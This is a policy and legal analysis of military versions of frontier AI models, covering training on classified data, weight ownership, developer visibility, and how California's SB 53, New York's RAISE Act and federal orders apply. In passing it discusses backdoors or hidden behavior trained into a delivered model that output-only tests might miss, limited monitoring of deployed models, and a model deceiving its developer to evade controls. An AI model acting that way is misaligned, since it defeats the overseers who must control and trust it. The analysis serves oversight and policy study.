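In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a defense official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing a plan for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. This would be case 3. According to The Decoder, it would be the first time that material such as surveillance reports or battlefield assessments became part of a model. According to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, the plan is attractive because a model trained this way could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations resembling past events that were never made public.

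Companies had already done some classified work without changing a model's weights. Anthropic's complaint describes a 2024 project with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. Getting permission for such work can be slow. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

Under the plan, copies of the companies' models would be trained in a data center approved for classified projects. The Pentagon would remain the only owner of the data, and company employees could see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. This would make it harder for engineers to find faults in a training run, which they often do by reading the examples that caused them.

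Engadget's account also leaves unclear whether the models fall under case 3 or case 4, because it refers at one point to the companies training them and at another to the Pentagon training them. If government staff ran the training and the company only gave advice, the result would be a case 4 model, and the company might know little about how it behaved.

The Pentagon planned to test how well the models perform with unclassified data before using classified data. The reports don't make clear whether those tests include training. If they do, the trial models fall in case 2. A good result would show that the method improves the model's work. To learn how easily training data can be extracted from the model, the testers would also have to plant invented secrets in the data and try to extract them.

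Leakage is the main objection to the plan. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the information was unlikely to reach the public, because the models would serve only the military. The danger is that people with different clearances across the department might use the same model. A search system can check a user's clearance before it opens a document, but a trained model has no equivalent step, because training spreads information from a report across the weights without marking who may see it. An officer could ask an ordinary question about a foreign port, receive a detail from a report that only a few dozen people were allowed to read, and not notice.

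The safest way to keep a model from revealing secrets to users who aren't cleared to see them is to train each copy only on material that all its users may see. The military would then have to maintain many copies, and it would lose some of the benefit of combining sources. Filtering the answers is cheaper, but the filter would have to recognize a secret even when the model paraphrases it.

The public does not know whether such training has begun. Engadget wrote that OpenAI and xAI were the likely participants, since both had recently signed agreements, and that Anthropic might be left out. In September 2026 Vincent described the new models in use on military systems, and Biddle described the contract papers, but neither reported any training on classified data. The blacked-out "refinement" work in OpenAI's agreement could be this kind of training or something much more ordinary. Because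 the data and the facility are both secret, the training could start without producing any public evidence.

### Who owns and holds the weights

The owner of the data doesn't necessarily own a model trained on it. Under the March plan, as reported, the Pentagon would own the data, but the reports don't mention ownership of the resulting weights. The published terms of the 2025 agreements include little about such rights. The clause that OpenAI has quoted from its contract says the department may "use the AI System for all lawful purposes", which allows use of the system but doesn't transfer ownership. In cases 1 and 2, the company most likely keeps its rights in the weights and licenses the government to use them.

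In case 3, possession could matter more than legal title. A company might own the new weights but be unable to take them out of the building, because they could contain traces of secret documents. It could not put the improvements into its public model or let safety staff without clearances test the military one. In case 4, the agency or contractor already has what it needs to train the model again, and the developer is protected mainly by the restrictions in the contract.

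A third party may also hold the copy. Anthropic supplies Claude Gov either to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and users reach it through partners' platforms. A cloud provider can let a customer use a model without giving them access to copy its weights, so the military's daily use of Claude Gov doesn't show that the military could retrain it.

### What the company can see and change after installation

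Anthropic's lawsuit produced the best evidence on this point, because the Pentagon's case against the company depended on it. In a memo of March 2, 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable its model or alter the model's behavior during a military operation. He also wrote that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data and could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

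Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave a different account in a sworn declaration. He said that once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The model doesn't degrade or change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. Updating it requires training a new model to replace it.

Before each new model is deployed, cloud providers and the Pentagon run their security tests and evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with earlier baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

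Anthropic had an interest in showing that it had no hidden control, but the Pentagon could have contradicted Ramasamy and did not. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the evidence unrebutted and noted that the government had relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in its own arguments. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Part of Michael's concern still applies to every supplier, because a developer could in principle train an unwanted behavior into a model before delivery, and tests that look only at the model's responses might miss it.

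Anthropic can see very little of what the military does with Claude Gov, and it cannot view the Pentagon's prompts. The public version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot affect the model's behavior. The usage policy for military work is therefore, in the court's words, "a purely contractual limit".

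Biddle reports that Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and that Amodei did not know. That answer fits Ramasamy's account. If Claude Gov went badly wrong on a classified network, Anthropic would probably find out only if the military or a contractor told the company.

The operator can swap one model for another on a classified network in minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, although retraining the people who relied on the old one takes much longer. But a company that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model can only offer new weights, and the military decides whether and when to install them.

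OpenAI describes a more active role for itself. It says its models for classified work run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that OpenAI operates. The stack includes classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into permitted and forbidden. OpenAI says it can update them and use them to verify independently that nobody breaks its limits on use. Safety researchers with clearances also stay "in the loop". Updating a classifier doesn't change the main model's weights, so OpenAI could do all of this with a case 1 model.

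OpenAI's account is weaker evidence than Ramasamy's because the company was publicly defending a deal it had just signed, the system it described was not yet in use, and the government has redacted the contract section on system oversight that might confirm the account. If the account is accurate, OpenAI can watch and interrupt military use in ways that Anthropic never could, even though the Pentagon justified excluding Anthropic partly by citing a fear of interference. The court's findings suggest one explanation, which is that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic. By the end of the case, that was its only objection specific to the company. Another possibility is that OpenAI has less control in practice than its statement implies, for instance because the military must approve each update before it reaches the classified network.

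## California and New York reporting laws

When a company's model runs on a classified network, the company may learn little about how the military uses it, and outsiders learn less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, could still force some disclosure. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the two states' rules by the law firm Cooley, SB 53 was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier model developers. New York's version takes effect a year after California's.

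The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no general exemption for military models. By contrast, AB 2013, California's 2024 law requiring developers to publish documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems, exempts systems that a developer builds for national security, military or defense purposes and offers only to a federal body. SB 53 has several narrower provisions, some in its definitions and one on its last page, that reduce what a company must report about government work.

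### Counting the computation

The act defines a frontier model as a foundation model above the 10^26 threshold. The compute counted toward that threshold includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning and "other material modifications." A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks. A model trained from scratch only to find ships in radar images would fall outside the act at any size.

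Suppose a company trains a commercial model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then fine-tunes a copy for the military with 3 × 10^23 more:

3 × 10^26 + 3 × 10^23 = 3.003 × 10^26

The military work adds a tenth of one percent. The commercial model was already over the threshold, and the military copy stays over it. A smaller company might start with a model of 9 × 10^25 operations and give it 2 × 10^25 more:

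9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

In this case the act covers the military version but not the commercial model. This should be rare, because the further training would have to use 2 × 10^25 operations, thousands of times what ordinary fine-tuning on a billion word fragments takes.

The sum is harder to apply when two organizations share the training. If the smaller company hands over its weights and a defense contractor adds the last 2 × 10^25 operations, the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, but neither company used that many. The act defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On a plain reading, neither company qualifies. The state could argue that the count includes the original run regardless of who paid for it, which would put the contractor's model over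 the threshold and make the contractor a frontier developer. New York uses the same definition, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain other developers' frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

Developers can also distill a large model by training a small one to imitate its answers, which takes far less computation. New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the state dropped that provision when it amended the law to match California's. A distilled model small enough for a drone could therefore fall outside both laws while keeping much of the large model's skill.

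Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are well above that threshold, and so is xAI now that SpaceX's revenue counts toward its total.

### When a company deploys a model

The leading models of these four companies probably exceed the computation threshold before any military work begins, so the threshold does little to determine whether a report is due. A developer must publish a report only when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and both terms leave much room for argument.

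Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it supplies the model to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The third party can be a single customer on a secret network. But supplying a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, and the 2025 Pentagon agreements may fall under this exception because they are for prototypes, which people build to test.

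The definition depends on why a company makes a model available, so the title of the agreement should not decide whether the purpose is evaluation. If engineers at an Air Force laboratory spend two months trying to break a model, the purpose is evaluation and no report is due. A company could argue that the same is true of everything it supplies under a prototype agreement, but the argument is much weaker for ChatGPT Mil, which military staff use for everyday paperwork, and for the models now used on Maven. An officer who drafts a supply plan with a model is not evaluating it, even if the contract calls it a prototype and the company collects the officer's complaints.

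Deciding when to publish the report is harder. It is due before or at deployment, but a military unit may receive a model for testing and then start using it in daily work because a commander likes the results. On a classified network, the company may not know when testing ended. Anthropic has said under oath that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. A cautious company would publish the report when it first delivers the model, or have the contract set a date for the move from testing to deployment.

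It is also unclear whether a developer deploys a model by supplying its weights for an agency to retrain. The definition of deployment includes "modification" and "copying", so the developer appears to have deployed the model. But an agency that retrains a model is also developing it, and the definition makes an exception for supplying a model for development. The legislators probably meant that exception for contractors and outside testers who help a developer finish its own product. If it also covered customers who retrain a model for their own purposes, the word "modification" would apply to almost nothing.

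### When a modification is substantial

SB 53 does not specify when a change to a model counts as a substantial modification. Each large developer must describe in its published safety framework the criteria it uses to decide whether a change is large enough to require a report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that the bill sets no standards for these disclosures. The state can penalize a company for ignoring its own criteria, but no provision lets an official reject them as too lax.

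Whether a company has to issue a report on the 3 × 10^26 model depends on the company's test and on how it supplied the model. Suppose the small military training run made the model accept requests that it used to refuse. If the company's test is "five percent more training computation", it does not have to issue a report, because the run added only 0.1 percent, for a total of 3.003 × 10^26 operations. If its test is a marked change in behavior or risk, it does. If it supplied the model only for evaluation, it does not have to issue a report under either test.

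| Training case | Is it a frontier model? | Is a public report due? | Who must report a serious incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commercial model, only configured for government | Yes, if the commercial model is | Probably no new one | The developer |
| 2. Company fine-tunes on unclassified data | Yes, if the total passes 10^26 | Yes, if the military gets it for real work and the company's own test treats the change as substantial | The developer |
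| 3. Company trains on classified data | Yes, if the total passes 10^26 | On the same conditions, but secrecy may empty the report or prevent it | The developer, within the limits of secrecy law |
| 4. Government or another contractor retrains supplied weights | Probably, if the total passes 10^26 | Perhaps from the developer for supplying the weights, probably not for the retrained version | Unclear, and the developer may never hear of the incident |
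| 5. Model trained from scratch for government | Yes, if it is general-purpose and passes 10^26 | Yes, if a company trains it and delivers it for use | The company, or probably nobody if an agency trained it |

A change in configuration alone can still affect safety, since a company might switch off a filter that had blocked dangerous answers. Under SB 53, the filter is probably not part of the model. The act defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which a lawyer could argue includes the filter, but the rest of the act treats weights and training as what makes a model.

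Even a full report on a government version would leave out much of what people want to know about it. The report must give the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part. The report does not have to name the customer, describe the training data or give a refusal rate. Terms that one customer negotiated are not generally applicable, so the report would not have to include an "all lawful uses" clause. The Pentagon was already using Claude Gov when the act took effect, so only later versions could require a report.

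### Duties that do not wait for deployment

A large developer's safety framework must apply to its frontier models, and the company must comply with it whether or not it has released a model outside the company. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are due every three months unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule.

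"Internal use" has no definition. If a company's own staff work with a military model for weeks before delivery, that looks like internal use. If military testers run the model at their own site, the company isn't using it internally, and delivery for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. The model may then be left out of both the quarterly summaries and the public report, though the framework still covers it.

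Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents, which developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals the weights, and death or bodily injury follows;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

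If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency.

The incident rules cover more government work than the public report does, because they apply even without a deployment or a substantial change to the model. They still have gaps. If a foreign spy copied a military model's weights without hurting anyone, the company would not have to report it under this act. The deception category covers a model that deceives its developer, so one that deceived the officers running it on a classified network would qualify only if the deception also undermined the developer's controls. The reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and it may never discover one in a model it cannot observe.

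The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders won't see them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with details anonymized and combined, and anything that would compromise national security left out. Readers probably won't be able to tell whether an incident involved a military model.

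The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. For government versions of models, this ban could matter more than the reporting duties, since companies talk publicly about their military models even when they publish no formal report. If a company knowingly and falsely announced that its classified model kept its protections against helping with biological weapons, California could sue over the announcement.

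### Lawful federal activity

A "catastrophic risk" under the act is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The Assembly committee's analysis lists this among several exemptions that legislators added to answer the bill's opponents.

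The exclusion leaves out risks from lawful federal activity, but the act still covers the model itself. If the Air Force lawfully uses a model to plan a strike that kills 60 people, the company need not assess or report that outcome. If someone steals the same model and uses it to make a nerve agent, the risk counts, because theft is not lawful federal activity. The risk also counts if the model escapes its operator's control.

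The word "lawful" makes the exclusion hard to challenge. To show that a military operation fell outside it, California would have to argue that the federal government had broken the law, and it probably couldn't get the evidence it needed. The American airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren would count only if a frontier model had contributed materially to the deaths, the model's part fitted one of the three kinds of conduct above, and the strike was not lawful.

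### Secrecy and federal contracts

A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe and justify the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the original for five years. The company makes these decisions itself and doesn't have to submit the original to anyone, although the attorney general could seek it in a lawsuit.

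This works reasonably well for a known product with a few sensitive details. In a report on an unclassified military model, for example, the company might note that it had removed two cyberattack test results for national security reasons, and readers would at least know that the tests took place. If the model's existence is secret, even a note could reveal too much, so the public might see nothing.

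The act lets a company redact only the documents it publishes. It has no matching provision for incident reports and internal-use summaries, which go privately to the state. Federal law bars a company from giving classified information to state staff who lack the required clearance, so the company would have to leave that information out or withhold the report.

Under a much broader clause at the end of SB 53, a frontier developer's contract with a federal body prevails over any duty in the act that "strictly conflicts" with it. If a contract forbids the company to disclose that a model exists, the company doesn't have to publish a report on that model. If the contract only requires Pentagon approval before publication, there is arguably no strict conflict until the company asks and the Pentagon refuses. The word "strictly" suggests that legislators meant cases where complying with both the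 act and the contract is impossible, not just inconvenient, but the act doesn't define the term.

The Pentagon and a company negotiate most of the terms of a prototype agreement, so they can largely write their own exemption. A company that redacts a report must describe the redaction where it can, but it doesn't have to tell the state or the public when it relies on the contract clause. The government has blacked out so much of the 2025 agreements and their amendments that outsiders can't check whether any of them contains such a conflict.

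The clause removes only the duty that conflicts with the contract, so a secrecy term would not excuse a company from following its own safety framework. The act refers simply to "a contract", which probably includes a prototype agreement, even though federal law does not treat one as a procurement contract. The clause covers only contracts between a federal body and a frontier developer. Anthropic's models first reached classified systems through Palantir, and the clause would not cover a secrecy term in a contract between those two companies. Federal secrecy law would still protect anything classified, but a confidentiality agreement between two companies would not override SB 53.

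### When an agency does the training

SB 53 places its duties on a "person" who has trained a frontier model, but it never defines "person". California courts are reluctant to read that word in a general statute to include government bodies. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), for example, the state's Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" who could be sued under California's False Claims Act. A federal agency has stronger protection, because the US Constitution prevents a state from regulating it directly. If the Army retrains a model with its own staff and computers, California almost certainly can't require it to report.

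A contractor that retrains a model for the Army is plainly a "person" under these laws, but it may not be subject to the duties, because it may not itself have used enough computation to be a frontier developer. The original developer remains covered, though it can report only what it knows, and it is debatable whether the retrained copy is still one of "its" models. Retraining by someone other than the developer is therefore the easiest way for a very capable model to end up with no one required to report on it.

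### Penalties, federal substitutes and whistleblowers

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. An earlier version of the bill set the limit at $10 million. The penalty applies to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, make forbidden statements, or fail to follow their own frameworks. The money is trivial for companies of this size, and they would probably worry more about publicity or a court order to produce documents.

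In November 2026 the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit against OpenAI, one of the Pentagon's suppliers, over cybersecurity incidents at the company. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. California is thus willing to sue a developer over what happens during testing, but a case about a model that the Pentagon had ordered would face constitutional and evidential obstacles that this one may not.

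A developer can sometimes meet SB 53's incident-reporting requirement by following a federal rule instead. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its reporting standards are equivalent to or stricter than SB 53's and it aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. The federal document doesn't have to require a report to California, so if the office designated a suitable Pentagon rule, a company could report a military model's failure to the Pentagon alone and still comply with SB 53.

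Information can also come out through employees. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop certain staff from warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the employee who made the report. These protections apply to foundation models generally, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so they cover small military models that fall outside the reporting duties.

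SB 53's whistleblower protections cover few people. A "covered employee" must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who installs software at a military headquarters may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law might help. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. An employee with a clearance can safely report classified information only to a federal official authorized to receive it. SB 53 can stop a company from firing that employee, but it can't prevent a federal prosecution for giving the information to a state lawyer.

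### Where New York differs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, it shares California's threshold, definition of "deploy", exclusion of lawful federal activity and redaction rules. Cooley notes that New York removed the act's section protecting whistleblowers.

New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. That would make it harder for a company to delay reporting credible but unconfirmed news from a military customer. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports go to a new office in the Department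 of Financial Services. That office can also write rules and add reporting requirements, while California gave its emergency office no comparable general power.

The two states' wording on government work differs in ways that could matter more than the deadline. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's text of the amendments, defines a person as an individual, a company or another "nongovernmental organization", so the law doesn't cover an agency that retrains a model. The text has no exception for conflicts with federal contracts. A secrecy term that would remove a duty in California would therefore not do so in New York, unless federal law overrode the state's rule. Companies that report incidents under an approved federal rule must also send New York copies at the same time, which closes the gap in California's law.

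New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A model that soldiers use at Fort Drum, New York, would seem to qualify even if its developer trained it in Texas. California's act has no express territorial limit, but Cooley points out that the state's courts generally presume that California statutes don't apply outside the state. A company could invoke that presumption for a model it trained in one state and delivered to the Pentagon in Virginia.

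New York also requires every large developer to file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The statement lists the company, its main owners and its contact people, but not its models, so it would reveal nothing about a military version.

### Enforcing the duties against a federal contractor

The doctrine of intergovernmental immunity bars states from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it or those it deals with. The doctrine comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law prevail over state law. It clearly protects the Pentagon, but protects a private company working for the Pentagon only in some circumstances.

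The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states, applied intergovernmental immunity to a contractor in *Boeing v. Movassaghi* (2014). The Department of Energy had hired Boeing to help clean up radioactive contamination at the Santa Susana Field Laboratory near Los Angeles, which decades of rocket tests and nuclear research had polluted. California passed a law that set a stricter cleanup standard for that one site and gave a state agency power to enforce it. The court struck down the law because it directly regulated the federal government's work by telling its contractor how to do the cleanup, replacing federal standards with the state's. The court also found the law discriminatory because California did not hold other polluted sites to the same standard.

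In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges took the same approach to a ban. California had prohibited privately run detention centers, and the federal immigration agency relied on private companies to hold people in the state. The judges held that the ban was probably unconstitutional as applied to the agency's centers because, although it regulated companies, it would have given California control over how a federal agency did its job.

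An AI developer could argue from these cases that the Pentagon decides which model it needs and when, and that a state can't attach conditions to delivery. The argument is strongest when the state enforces a company's own safety framework. Suppose a framework requires the company to hold back any model with a certain cyberattack capability until it adds safeguards, and the Pentagon orders such a model without the safeguards. If California fined the company for delivering it, the state would be penalizing a product the federal government had requested. That closely resembles the Boeing case, even though the company wrote the standard.

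The states have a good defense of plain reporting duties. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld state rules that required out-of-state suppliers selling liquor to military bases to file monthly reports and label the bottles. The rules raised the price the military paid for liquor, but they regulated the suppliers, not the government. A Ninth Circuit panel reasoned similarly in *Nwauzor v. GEO Group* (2025), when it upheld a verdict that the detention company, like other private employers, owed Washington State's minimum wage to detainees who worked for it in a federal detention center.

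SB 53 applies to every developer of sufficiently large models, whoever its customers are, and doesn't prohibit any sale. Its exclusion for lawful federal activity treats the federal government better than anyone else. California therefore has a strong case for requiring a report on a commercial model that a company merely configures for the military, and a fairly strong case when the company fine-tunes the model on unclassified data. Its case is weaker when the training takes place in a government facility with classified data, because the state would then be asking about an activity that is close to the government's own.

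New York's disclosure statement may be more open to challenge. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not require a builder to get a state license before working on an Air Force base, because the state would in effect be reviewing the federal government's choice of contractor. The comparison is imperfect because New York doesn't judge whether developers are fit to work, but the state does forbid them to operate there until they have filed and paid. The Boeing and GEO decisions do not bind the federal courts in New York, which are in a different circuit.

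A state attorney general, such as California's, might also have a sound legal theory but be unable to prove what the company had trained. The federal government could refuse to release documents or invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep sensitive evidence out of court.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could end much of this argument by passing a law that overrides state laws, but it hadn't done so by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year in which the main attempts to override them were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

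The order, signed by President Trump on December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from certain federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules can implicitly override laws like Colorado's. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor the commission can cancel a state law on their own. He is right that an order to federal officials does not repeal SB 53. A court would have to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law.

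The administration can still pressure states by suing them. After xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled. xAI has also challenged California's training-data law. A district court refused to block that law, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A broad ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53, since both laws require developers to publish information.

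Several bills would go further than the executive actions. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that a House draft from June could override three state laws on frontier developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

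The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is narrower. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a July summary from Trahan's office, describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" that states place on AI developers over catastrophic risk. According to Broadband Breakfast, the ban would cover risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which is most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. The word "new" could exempt existing laws, but it could also lead to a dispute over whether New York's law counts as new, since the governor signed it before the bill appeared but it takes effect in January.

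In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal law would survive. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so the approach has a better chance there than before. Someone would still have to decide whether California's act, which gives way to a secrecy term in a Pentagon contract, protects people more than the federal law does.

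## Federal civilian reporting and testing

No federal law does what the California and New York laws do. From October 2023 to January 2025, however, the largest developers had to report to the Commerce Department, and this duty could have covered models made for the military.

### The reporting duty of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that could be good at dangerous tasks, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president steer industry toward national defense and collect information from companies for that purpose.

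Until Commerce wrote a technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California later adopted. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23. Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used its powers under the act to compel reports.

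Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024. Each quarter, a company would have had to tell the bureau whether it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

A company training a very large model under a defense contract would probably have had to report it. Neither the order's reporting section nor the proposed rule exempted military work, and both based their thresholds on computation, regardless of the customer. Commerce justified the rule partly by the defense industry's need for safe and reliable models.

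Fine-tuning is a harder case because the order and the proposed rule measured computation differently. The order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which arguably included a military copy fine-tuned from such a model. The proposed rule applied to a single training run of that size, which ordinary fine-tuning never approaches. But a company whose commercial model had already exceeded the threshold would have had to answer the bureau's questions about its other dual-use models, which could have included a military one. A contractor that only fine-tuned another company's weights would probably have had nothing to report. The order required companies to report, not government agencies, so the Army could have retrained a model with its own staff without reporting it.

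Secrecy would have been a smaller obstacle than it is under California's law, because Commerce has staff with security clearances. The public would probably still have learned nothing, because the Defense Production Act protects confidential business information.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation. Commerce never finished the rule. OpenAI signed the first of the Pentagon agreements five months after the revocation, so the duty never applied to work under any of them.

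### The executive order of June 2026

The main federal measure now is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Some of its tasks resemble those in the revoked order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but compulsory reporting is not one of them.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, treats a model as a "covered frontier model" if its ability in cyber operations passes a level that officials set through a classified benchmarking process. It sets no computation threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting White House officials, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other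 trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a licensing or preclearance requirement.

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days of access. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, says that some industry officials had wanted 14 days and that the final version gave Commerce a role the draft had not. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) run the process and only have to consult Commerce, which received the compulsory reports under Biden's order.

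Treasury and Homeland Security are civilian departments, so what a developer hands over can go outside the military. But the NSA, whose director makes the central decision, is part of the Defense Department, which buys these models.

The order has no provision for models made for the military, and such models fit its process poorly. The 30 days are counted back from a release to other partners, and a company may never release a Pentagon version to anyone else. The process also measures only a model's skill at cyberattacks. A model trained on classified intelligence reports might reveal secrets to an officer not authorized to see them, even if it were no better at cyberattacks than the commercial original. If a company fine-tuned a military model to find flaws in software, the NSA could well want to test it, and the order would allow that. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it would be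 checking a product that another part of the same department had ordered.

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directly concerns military and intelligence use. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals" and to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, controllable and lawful. The Service's account mentions no report to a civilian body.

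The White House has kept private the framework that details the voluntary process. An official told Axios that it was complete by its August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would see the details. The White House still had not released it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unreleased in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not establish which models it covers. The public therefore cannot tell whether the framework includes a rule on government versions or excludes them.

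Some also dispute how voluntary the process is in practice. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes it as voluntary "in name only". The Congressional Research Service provides some evidence for this view, noting that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that has seen the government do this has a strong reason to cooperate. Still, pressure is a weaker basis for oversight than a legal duty, because officials can apply it to one company and not another, and they can ignore a model they ordered themselves.

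### The September accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed two more documents. One was the "super intelligence" naming order, which concerns only the government's vocabulary (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The other was a two-page accord with the leaders of six companies, including all four that signed the 2025 Pentagon agreements.

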